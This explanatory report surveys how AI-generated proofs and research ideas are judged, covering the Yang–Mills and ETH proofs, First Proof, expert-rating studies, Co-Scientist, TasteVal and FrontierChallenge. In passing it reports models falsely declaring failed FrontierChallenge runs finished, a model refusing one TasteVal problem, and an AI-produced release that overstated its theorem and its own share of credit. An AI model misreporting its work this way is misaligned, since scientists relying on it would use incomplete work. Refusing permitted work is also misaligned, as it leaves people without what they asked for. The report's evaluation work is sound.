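Yang–Mills theory dates to 1954 (4gravitons, 2026, *Yang-Mills Exists*) and is the basis of the modern theory of the strong nuclear force, which holds atomic nuclei together. Physicists have used it successfully for decades, but nobody had shown that the quantum version is mathematically well defined in four dimensions (three of space and one of time). In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that it is. This result is also proved, and it settles half of another Millennium Prize problem. The other half, the "mass gap", is to prove that the lightest particle in the theory has a mass above zero.

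Before publishing the material, OpenAI gave it to a committee of five outside experts chaired by David Gross, a physicist who won a Nobel Prize for work on the strong force. The committee writes in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) that a computer can settle whether the formal proof is valid. The hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced", so the committee spent much of its time checking that the definitions in the Lean code matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics.

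The theorem OpenAI offered was slightly too weak to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. It is as if someone announced a new prime number above a million but proved only that the number was odd and above a million. The proof would be valid, and the number might be prime, but the proof wouldn't establish that it was. The committee then wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's construction passed them.

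Douglas and colleagues also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work that the construction builds on. This matters to a historian or a prize committee, though not to someone who only wants to use the theorem. It also makes the AI's contribution look larger than it was, since readers may assume that the model invented whatever the paper doesn't attribute to someone else.

The committee itself drew criticism for withholding the proof while checking it. It still thinks a short, fixed delay is useful, because the public then gets the proof with an explanation of what it establishes. But it decided that physicists as a whole should set such a policy. On November 25 it released all of OpenAI's remaining material, marked as unassessed.

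### How much of the work the AI did

Credit for a discovery depends on who chose the problem, suggested the approach, found the main idea, corrected mistakes and wrote the paper. The phrase "discovered by AI" could mean that a model did anything from one of these steps to all of them.

Two proofs from October 2026 show what a company can disclose. Both refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle has n variables, each true or false, and a list of conditions that each involve up to three of them. The task is to find out whether some choice of values satisfies every condition. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ attempts, or about 10³⁰ for 100 variables. Computer scientists knew faster methods, but these also took exponential time. Under the hypothesis, any method takes at least 2ᶜⁿ steps on the hardest puzzles, for some fixed number c above zero.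 The new algorithms have an exponent that becomes an ever smaller fraction of n as n grows, so no such c exists.

According to the provenance statement published with Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. The page is also labeled "Primarily AI-generated text" and "Human understanding: some parts". The second label is an unusually frank admission that Anthropic published a result that no person fully understood.

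OpenAI announced its own refutation on October 26. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI credited an internal AI system and published the manuscript and Lean code. These help others check the result, but they cannot show how much people contributed to it. A provenance statement is more useful for that, although readers have to trust the company that wrote it.

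Even in Anthropic's statement, "no human input" applies to the core algorithm. Somebody presumably gave the model the problem, and the statement includes neither the prompt nor the number of failed attempts. If a company tries a thousand open problems and reports one success, the success is real, but the model is less reliable than the report suggests. Two companies' models refuted the same hypothesis within days of each other, which is some evidence that neither success depended on one brilliant human hint.

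The human contribution to an AI result can turn out to be larger than first described, as in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort. Buckmaster says that OpenAI first said the model had simply been given the problem statement. During the same call, Buckmaster learned that a whole team had worked on the project, had set the model easier problems first and had tried several approaches. However, the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that OpenAI's paper describes itself as the output of mathematicians and AI models working together.

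The two discoveries also took different amounts of computing. The Navier–Stokes proof took about 130 billion output tokens, more than 9,000 times as many as Anthropic reports for its algorithm. Both are AI discoveries, but only a few organizations could have paid for the proof.

### First Proof's unpublished questions

A group of mathematicians designed First Proof to measure what AI can do on research questions without these uncertainties. Kolda explains in *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* that the ten questions came from the organizers' own research. The organizers had solved them but not published the answers, so a model couldn't find a solution in the literature or reproduce one from its training data.

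In the first round, in February 2026, the organizers posted the questions online and gave everyone a week to solve them. OpenAI claimed to have solved six, according to Anthropic (2026). The Harvard Mathematics Department reports that AI systems together solved at least six of the ten. But nobody formally graded the solutions, and some were nearly impossible to check. Keeping the answers secret had dealt with contamination, but it was still hard to tell how much the models had done alone and how much mathematicians had coached them.

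The organizers therefore set up a nonprofit and stricter rules for a second round. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that companies that wanted to take part had to meet new requirements. The organizers tested four systems: ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses that used publicly available models. According to Harvard CMSA's *First Proof, Second Batch*, mathematicians refereed the solutions blind and gave each one of four grades: essentially flawless, publishable with minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or rejected.

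The best system got six or seven of the ten questions basically right. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* took this as a sign that language models were becoming useful but deeply flawed research assistants. The system did about as well as all the first-round systems together, but the two sets of questions may not have been equally hard. With only ten questions, a score of 65% has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, so the test can't separate systems of similar quality.

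By the end of the year, the C– was also a poor description of what AI could do in mathematics. The grading took place in June, and OpenAI's unreleased model solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September. The two results are compatible, since First Proof tested public systems and OpenAI spent millions of dollars on one problem.

First Proof leaves out part of research on purpose. The organizers chose the questions, so the test doesn't show whether a model can find one worth asking. They also already had the answers, so even a perfect solution would have added little to mathematics. First Proof gives good evidence about correctness and the AI's contribution, but almost none about importance.

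### Why experts disagree about importance

Experts who agree that a result is correct and new may still disagree about its importance, because they want different things from it. An engineer may want a use for it, while a mathematician may care about the answer itself or the methods in the proof.

An answer to the Navier–Stokes problem has little practical use. Real fluids consist of molecules, so the infinite speeds in the equations don't occur in water or air. A few days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) wrote that neither answer would transform weather prediction, because engineers already know from experience how well their simulations work.

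The new algorithms for 3-SAT show an even starker contrast between practical and theoretical value. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from OpenAI's own paper that the best version tries every combination unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. The observable universe contains only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms, so no computer could ever store such a puzzle. The refutation still matters a great deal in theory, because researchers had assumed the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) to prove that many other problems are hard, and all those results have now lost their support. Szeider also checked OpenAI's Lean statement and found it correct, although it gives a weaker bound than the paper.

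Many mathematicians value a famous problem mainly for the ideas people develop while trying to solve it. Tao worried that an AI solution could spoil Navier–Stokes as a source of such ideas. The Association for Human Mathematics went further in its *AHM Statement on OpenAI's October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026), objecting that mathematicians never asked for this work and accusing OpenAI of disregarding the norms of research. These objections concern what is good for mathematics, and they would apply even if every proof in the release were correct.

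Later events have partly eased Tao's worry. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) lists the three proofs in order of how well people have "digested" them. The first, a proof of blowup for the Euler equations without an outside force, is readable. The second, for Navier–Stokes, still needs a proper write-up, but its strategy is clear. Alpöge and Buckmaster used a computer to find a flow that almost repeats its pattern at smaller and smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution exists nearby. The third, Alpöge's proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a central statement about prime numbers and related objects, exists only as an enormous body of Lean code. Mathematicians have so far learned the least from this proof, although its result is the most famous of the three.

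One sign experts look for is a simpler proof, because people can usually simplify an argument only once they understand it. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in October 2026 that researchers had posted simpler refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis within days. After Alpöge announced another AI-assisted proof with a poor write-up, Phillip Engel of the University of Illinois in Chicago wrote a clearer version and told Quanta Magazine that doing the computations had convinced him.

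Experts also ask whether the proof contains a method they can use elsewhere. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen responds to an AI proof about how well players who share quantum entanglement can do when they play many copies of a game at once. The proof starts where Yuen's own paper stopped. Yuen thought the calculations might take an afternoon to check, but still didn't understand why anyone would have tried this approach or what else it could prove. The proof will matter much more if the approach belongs to a broader theory than if it is an isolated trick.

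*After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) discusses whether AI might soon "solve" mathematics, as many people say it has solved chess and Go. The comparison works if mathematics is a list of questions to answer, but less well for an expert like Yuen, for whom a correct answer immediately raised several new questions.

The most reliable sign that a discovery is important is that others later use it, but this can take years. In 2023 Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa proved blowup for a version of the Euler equations with a rough outside force. Their result didn't meet the conditions of the Navier–Stokes prize, and most researchers in the field were using other methods. Three years later, two teams with far more computing power built on it, and one of them solved a Millennium Prize problem.

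## How AI-generated ideas and research are judged

A computer can check a proof, but no program can check whether a new explanation for a disease is right. People therefore judge most AI-generated research in one of four ways, and each has its own weakness:

| Method | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Experts rate the idea | Cheap enough for thousands of ideas | Experts tend to favor familiar ideas, and have no results to go on |
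| Researchers carry out the idea | Shows whether it works | Takes weeks per idea, and depends on who does the work |
| A laboratory tests the idea | Compares a claim with nature | People choose which ideas to test, so the results may not be typical |
| Statistics on a whole field | Cover what scientists actually do | Scientists who use AI differ from those who don't |

### Scientists rate ideas based on their own papers

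*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is an unusually large study of expert ratings, supervised by James Evans of the University of Chicago. The researchers started with 121,640 preprints, of which 68% were in biology, 20% in medicine, 9% in social science and 3% in chemistry. They left out the preprint site arXiv because many models have trained on its papers and might have memorized the hypotheses in them.

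An AI model extracted from each paper the puzzle the authors wanted to solve, its background, and the authors' hypotheses. Software then removed any case where the puzzle or background came too close to stating the authors' answer. Next, 26 models proposed hypotheses using only the puzzle and background. Each author rated five of these for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and the author's willingness to pursue them.

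Bao and colleagues invited 112,101 scientists, and 6,749 (about 6%) took part. Removing incomplete and careless answers left 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists. The participants resembled the other scientists in age, output, citations and earlier work with AI, although they may have been more curious about chatbots.

These are the 26 models:

| Developer | Reasoning models | Other models |
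|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o1, o3, o3-mini, o4-mini, o4-mini-deep-research | GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 |
| DeepSeek | R1 | V3 |
| Alibaba | Tongyi-deep-research | Qwen-Turbo |
| Google | None | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite, Gemma 3 (three sizes) |
| Meta | None | Llama 3.1 (three sizes) |
| Microsoft | None | Phi-3-mini, Phi-4 |
| Mistral | None | Ministral 3B, Mixtral 8×7B |
| xAI | None | Grok-3, Grok-3-mini |

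None is from Anthropic, and all of them are well behind the best models of late 2026.

The title of the study refers partly to null hypotheses, which predict that something has no effect, such as "this vitamin does not prevent colds". Only 0.8% of the papers contained one, and every model proposed them far less often than that. In 90.6% of the cases where a paper did contain a null hypothesis, none of the models proposed one. Bao and colleagues suspect that the training data is the cause, since scientists seldom publish experiments that found no effect. They also considered whether companies had trained the models to be too agreeable, but versions without that training did not consistently propose more null hypotheses.

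The gap is well established for these models, and it persisted when they had access to the paper's introduction or to web search. But the comparison slightly favors the scientists, who had preliminary results that no model had. The models also lack something found in fewer than one paper in a hundred.

The study also gives evidence against the common complaint that AI ideas are all alike. Bao and colleagues converted each hypothesis into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how far apart the hypotheses for the same paper were. Models that answer without reasoning first produced very similar ideas. The reasoning models' ideas were more varied, and their diversity did not differ significantly from that of the human authors' ideas. Most leading models now reason, so the complaint probably applies less to them, though varied ideas can still be bad.

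### What the scientists preferred

The scientists were more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own, which they rated as less novel but more feasible and more likely to be true. Probability mattered most to them. Each extra point for probability went with a 0.31-point increase in willingness to pursue the idea, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. By these figures, a scientist would slightly prefer an idea rated one point more likely to be true over one rated two points more novel.

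Highly cited scientists were less willing to pursue the AI's ideas, although they didn't rate them any worse. The difference in willingness between the least and most cited scientists was about half a point in the social sciences, but at most about a tenth of a point elsewhere. The highly cited scientists may distrust AI, since all the participants knew that the ideas came from it, or they may have enough ideas of their own.

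### Whether AI can do the rating

If AI could judge ideas as well as experts do, researchers could use it to sort through millions of ideas. Bao and colleagues had three models rate ideas using the same instructions as the scientists. The correlation between a model's ratings and the scientists' never exceeded 0.35, so a model's ratings account for at most about 12% of the variation in the scientists' ratings. The models gave nearly every idea a fairly good score, while the scientists rated weak ideas harshly.

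The models also rated the AI hypotheses higher than the scientists' own. For novelty, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the AI hypotheses an average of 6.67 and the scientists' hypotheses 4.36. The scientists did not rate their own hypotheses in this way, so we can't tell from the study how much of that difference is bias.

AI judges agree only weakly with scientists, partly because experts also disagree with each other. In reviews of 26,731 conference submissions, Bao and colleagues found that independent reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better only 61% of the time. When the AI judges compared two hypotheses directly, they agreed with the scientist 53–61% of the time, although rewording the question could change their answers. A small model that Bao and colleagues trained on the scientists' ratings did somewhat better, agreeing 62–69% of the time in biology.

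Newer models still have trouble judging research proposals. Anthropic collected 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and estimated that human researchers would agree with its answer key 77% of the time. Its best model, Claude Fable 5, reached 60%. With 92 pairs, the standard error is about 5 points, so the model was clearly worse than the researchers and only just better than a coin toss.

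### What ratings show about truth

Nobody has tested the hypotheses in the Chicago study, so the ratings show only what well-informed people believe and want to work on. An author knows the paper's subject better than almost anyone, but may also be attached to a theory. The author will probably rate a hypothesis that contradicts that theory as unlikely, even though it could be the most valuable of the five if true. An AI judge that agreed perfectly with the authors would share this bias.

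Another approach compares AI proposals with what scientists went on to publish. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with papers from 2026. The models often picked the same broad directions as the human researchers but did much worse at matching their concrete approaches. This method doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the proposals, but it measures how well a model predicts other people's choices. A good idea that nobody pursued in 2026 would therefore score badly.

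### Carrying out the ideas

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), reviewers who didn't know where an idea came from rated AI ideas as more novel than those of human experts, 5.64 to 4.84 on a scale of 1 to 10. All the ideas were about language models. Si, Hashimoto and Yang, from the same group, then tested the ideas in practice in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025). They randomly assigned 43 researchers one idea each to carry out, within topics the researchers had chosen and without telling them its source. Nineteen ideas came from human experts and 24 from a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

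The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on the work, and each wrote a short paper about it. Other experts then reviewed the papers, again without knowing whether each idea came from a person or an AI.

| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
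| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas lost their lead over the human ideas on every measure. Their scores fell significantly more, which is strong evidence that their first ratings were too high. The evidence that they ended up worse than the human ideas is much weaker, because the final difference could be due to chance when each idea is treated as one data point.

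The AI ideas' scores are unlikely to have fallen just because they were high by luck at first, since the ideas in the second study had initially scored about the same as those in the first study as a whole. Stricter reviewers can't explain the drop either, because the human ideas kept nearly the same scores for novelty, excitement and effectiveness.

The reviewers' comments suggest a better explanation. Before the experiments, they tended to assume that a method would work, and one wrote that a project would be worth publishing if the results were good. Afterward they could see that some methods barely improved on simple ones, cost too much to run or lacked a proper comparison. The AI had also proposed some impractical experiments. In six cases the researchers used an automatic test instead of the planned study with human judges, but the result was the same when Si and colleagues excluded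 those ideas.

The study covers only ideas about how to prompt language models, and it used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is long out of date. A newer model might propose better experiments. For most measures, though, an idea's score before anyone carried it out was only weakly related to its score afterward. A newer model may not fix that problem, because it comes from the reviewers.

Few people will repeat this kind of study for a large number of ideas, because the 43 projects took about 4,400 hours. By comparison, the scientists in the Chicago study spent an average of 15 minutes on the whole survey, or about three minutes per idea.

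### Google's AI co-scientist

Some of the best-known laboratory evidence concerns Co-Scientist, which Google built from several copies of its Gemini model, each with a different job. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) explain that a scientist gives the system a research goal. One part then proposes hypotheses, another criticizes them, and others rank them in a tournament and improve the winners.

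One test of Co-Scientist involved cf-PICIs, a kind of DNA that spreads between bacteria in a virus-like shell. Researchers wanted to know how the same kind of DNA could occur in many species of bacteria, since the viruses that infect bacteria, called phages, usually attack only a few. A phage's tail largely determines which species it attacks. A group at Imperial College London had found an answer in the laboratory but had not yet published it. Given the question, Co-Scientist proposed that the DNA can use the tails of various phages to reach more species, which matched the group's finding.

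The objection is that much of the answer had already been published. The Imperial group had reported in 2023 that these pieces of DNA steal tails from phages, which is a strong hint. José Penadés, one of the Imperial researchers and a co-author of Google's paper, has replied that parts of the answer had appeared separately and the system put them together. Both points can be right. Co-Scientist couldn't have copied the finding from a publication, but it needed only to extend a known mechanism from one phage to several. It also received a well-chosen question from people who knew there was an answer.

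The other laboratory results don't have this problem, because nobody knew the answers beforehand. Co-Scientist suggested existing drugs, alone and in combination, that might work against acute myeloid leukemia. Some killed cancer cells in a dish at doses that patients could realistically receive. It also proposed targets for treating liver scarring, and drugs aimed at these targets reduced signs of scarring in small lumps of lab-grown human liver tissue.

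These are real successes, but only at the laboratory stage of drug development. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) warns that people can mistake an idea that is ready for testing for a broader discovery. Experts helped select which of the drugs to test, so they deserve part of the credit.

To judge such results, readers need to know how often other choices would have succeeded. Suppose one existing drug in ten kills leukemia cells at the dose used. If three of a system's 30 suggestions work, it has done no better than picking drugs at random. Three successes among five suggestions would be impressive, because random picks would do that well less than 1% of the time.

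*When AI Does Science* (2025) applies this kind of check to KOSMOS, another AI system for research. KOSMOS had proposed that the activity of a set of 12 genes would predict how long prostate cancer patients stay disease-free after treatment. The audit compared this set with thousands of random sets of 12 genes. Many genes are active together in a tumor, so a random set may also predict the outcome, and a scientist who tested only the AI's set would not discover this.

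Google's evidence that Co-Scientist's ideas improve with more computing is weaker than its laboratory evidence. It comes mainly from the system's own tournament, in which AI ranks the hypotheses, and the Chicago study gives good reason to doubt AI judges. In a blind comparison, human experts also preferred Co-Scientist's hypotheses to those of other AI systems, but the comparison covered only 11 research problems.

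### TasteVal and the choice of experiments

Other tests give AI an entire piece of research to do. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well a model chooses experiments and learns from them. It contains eight problems in AI research, such as selecting training data for a language model. The model under test describes an experiment, and a second AI system, always the same one, writes the code and reports the result. The model then decides what to try next, and the cycle repeats until it has used 40 hours on a powerful chip.

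Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding system and limits but couldn't use AI to plan. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the standard for comparison. If the expert needed 40 hours on the chip to reach a score and a model reached it in 20, the model was twice as efficient.

Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts' best attempts. The confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model's lead is probably real but could be small. The model refused one of the eight problems, but leaving that problem out for everyone hardly changed the result. The comparison was fairly strict on the model, since it set the model's average over six attempts against the best human attempt. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert.

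The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. But the quality of their final results has doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of speeding up. A model can reach the expert's score much sooner than before and still finish only slightly above it.

The experts were still better than Claude Fable 5.1 at judging whether a result was meaningful. The model rarely repeated an experiment, while the strongest experts did so to measure how much the score varied, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation.

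Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 of the models' final solutions, and it found none with a completely new essential part. The experts' solutions had none either. The problems may not have required invention, so this result doesn't show that people are more original than AI.

### Twelve models and 97 scientific tasks

*FrontierChallenge* (2026), a test from the AI company Apodex, produced a much less favorable result. It covers 97 tasks in chemistry, biology, materials science and related fields. Each task specifies the data and everything the model has to deliver, which may include a report, tables, figures and working code. A model passes a task only if it meets every requirement.

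GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 did best, each passing 20 of the 97 tasks (20.6%). The other ten models were GPT-5.6 Terra, Kimi K3, Claude Opus 5, Qwen 3.8 Max, Qwen3.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.7 Flash, GLM-5.2 and Apodex 1.1. With 97 tasks, the standard error for the top score is about 4 points, so the test can't reliably separate the leaders from Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 5, which scored 17.5%. Apodex also tested its own model, which could be a conflict of interest, but *Apodex 1.1* (2026) reports a score of 12.4% for that model, well behind the leaders.

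The models usually completed most of the work. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 87.9 out of 100 with partial credit. Small chances of failure add up, as in the 32-step simulated hacking attack. A model that met each of 12 independent requirements 88% of the time would meet all 12 only about 22% of the time.

Some failures may also be due to the scoring. In electrochemistry and environmental science, the best average score was 94.9, yet no model passed any of the six tasks. The models may all have missed something difficult, or the grading program may have required something the instructions didn't make clear, as happened in SWE-bench Verified.

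The models' mistakes were still a practical problem because the models often failed to detect them. With Claude Code, one of the harnesses, 75.5% of unsuccessful runs ended with a message that the work was finished, and a scientist who trusted that message would have used incomplete work.

### Why the two tests seem to disagree

TasteVal could easily be quoted as proof that AI does research better than experts, and FrontierChallenge as proof that it fails at four research tasks out of five. Differences between model versions explain little of this contrast. Opus 5 passed 17.5% of the FrontierChallenge tasks, but it was about as efficient as the best human attempts on four of the TasteVal problems.

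TasteVal and FrontierChallenge measure different skills. TasteVal tests how well a model chooses experiments, and another system writes the code. In FrontierChallenge, the model is told what to do and has to do all of it correctly. TasteVal gives credit for any improvement and compares the model with people, while FrontierChallenge checks its work against a list of requirements, some of which human scientists might also miss.

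TasteVal also tells the model how well it is doing after each experiment. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score and the scoring method on four of the problems, Opus 5's efficiency fell by about half. With so few problems, that drop could be due to chance, but it is consistent with the false claims of completion in FrontierChallenge. Models seem to do much better with outside feedback on whether the last step worked, and much of science provides no such feedback.

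*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes a test closer to ordinary research. AI agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on the central question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the question. The test used only two papers, so it is weak evidence about research in general, but it suggests that a model can be good at running experiments without being able to answer an open question.

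### AI's effect on whole fields

Some researchers analyze published papers to learn what happens to science when millions of researchers use AI, which none of these tests measures. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), another study Evans worked on, covers 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, received almost five times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. But research that used AI covered a narrower range of topics and concentrated on areas with plenty of data. Much of it used older kinds of AI, so the findings aren't mainly about chatbots.

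Bao and colleagues looked for similar changes in 39 million papers in medicine and social science. The share of abstracts without a null result had been falling, but it rose after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The range of topics in medicine widened briefly and then narrowed. Research on COVID-19 was also declining in those years, which might account for some of the change in medicine.

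Other studies associate AI use with greater breadth. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that scientists who began writing with AI produced 24–89% more papers, depending on their field and background, and cited a wider range of work, including newer and less famous papers. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) links AI use to more novel combinations of ideas and more citations. These findings don't necessarily contradict the narrowing, because each scientist may read more widely while many move toward the same popular topics.

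More papers don't necessarily mean more knowledge. Complex writing used to be a sign of a better paper, but among papers written with AI it is now a sign of a worse one. Editors who relied on polished prose to sort submissions now need another method.

Studies that compare scientists who use AI with those who don't have the same problem as similar studies of programmers, because the most productive people may adopt AI first. In a hypothetical group of 100 scientists, 25 publish six papers a year, 75 publish two, and AI makes no difference to their output. If 20 of the productive scientists use AI but only 15 of the others do, users will average about 4.3 papers and non-users about 2.3, so a study would find that users publish almost twice as much. Researchers can adjust for past output and field, but adjusting for ambition or a talented new student is much harder.

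These comparisons will get even harder as non-users become rare. Nearly half of the scientists surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues already use AI daily. A funder could get better evidence by randomly choosing which laboratories receive an expensive new AI system first, then tracking what each group publishes and which of its findings other laboratories replicate.
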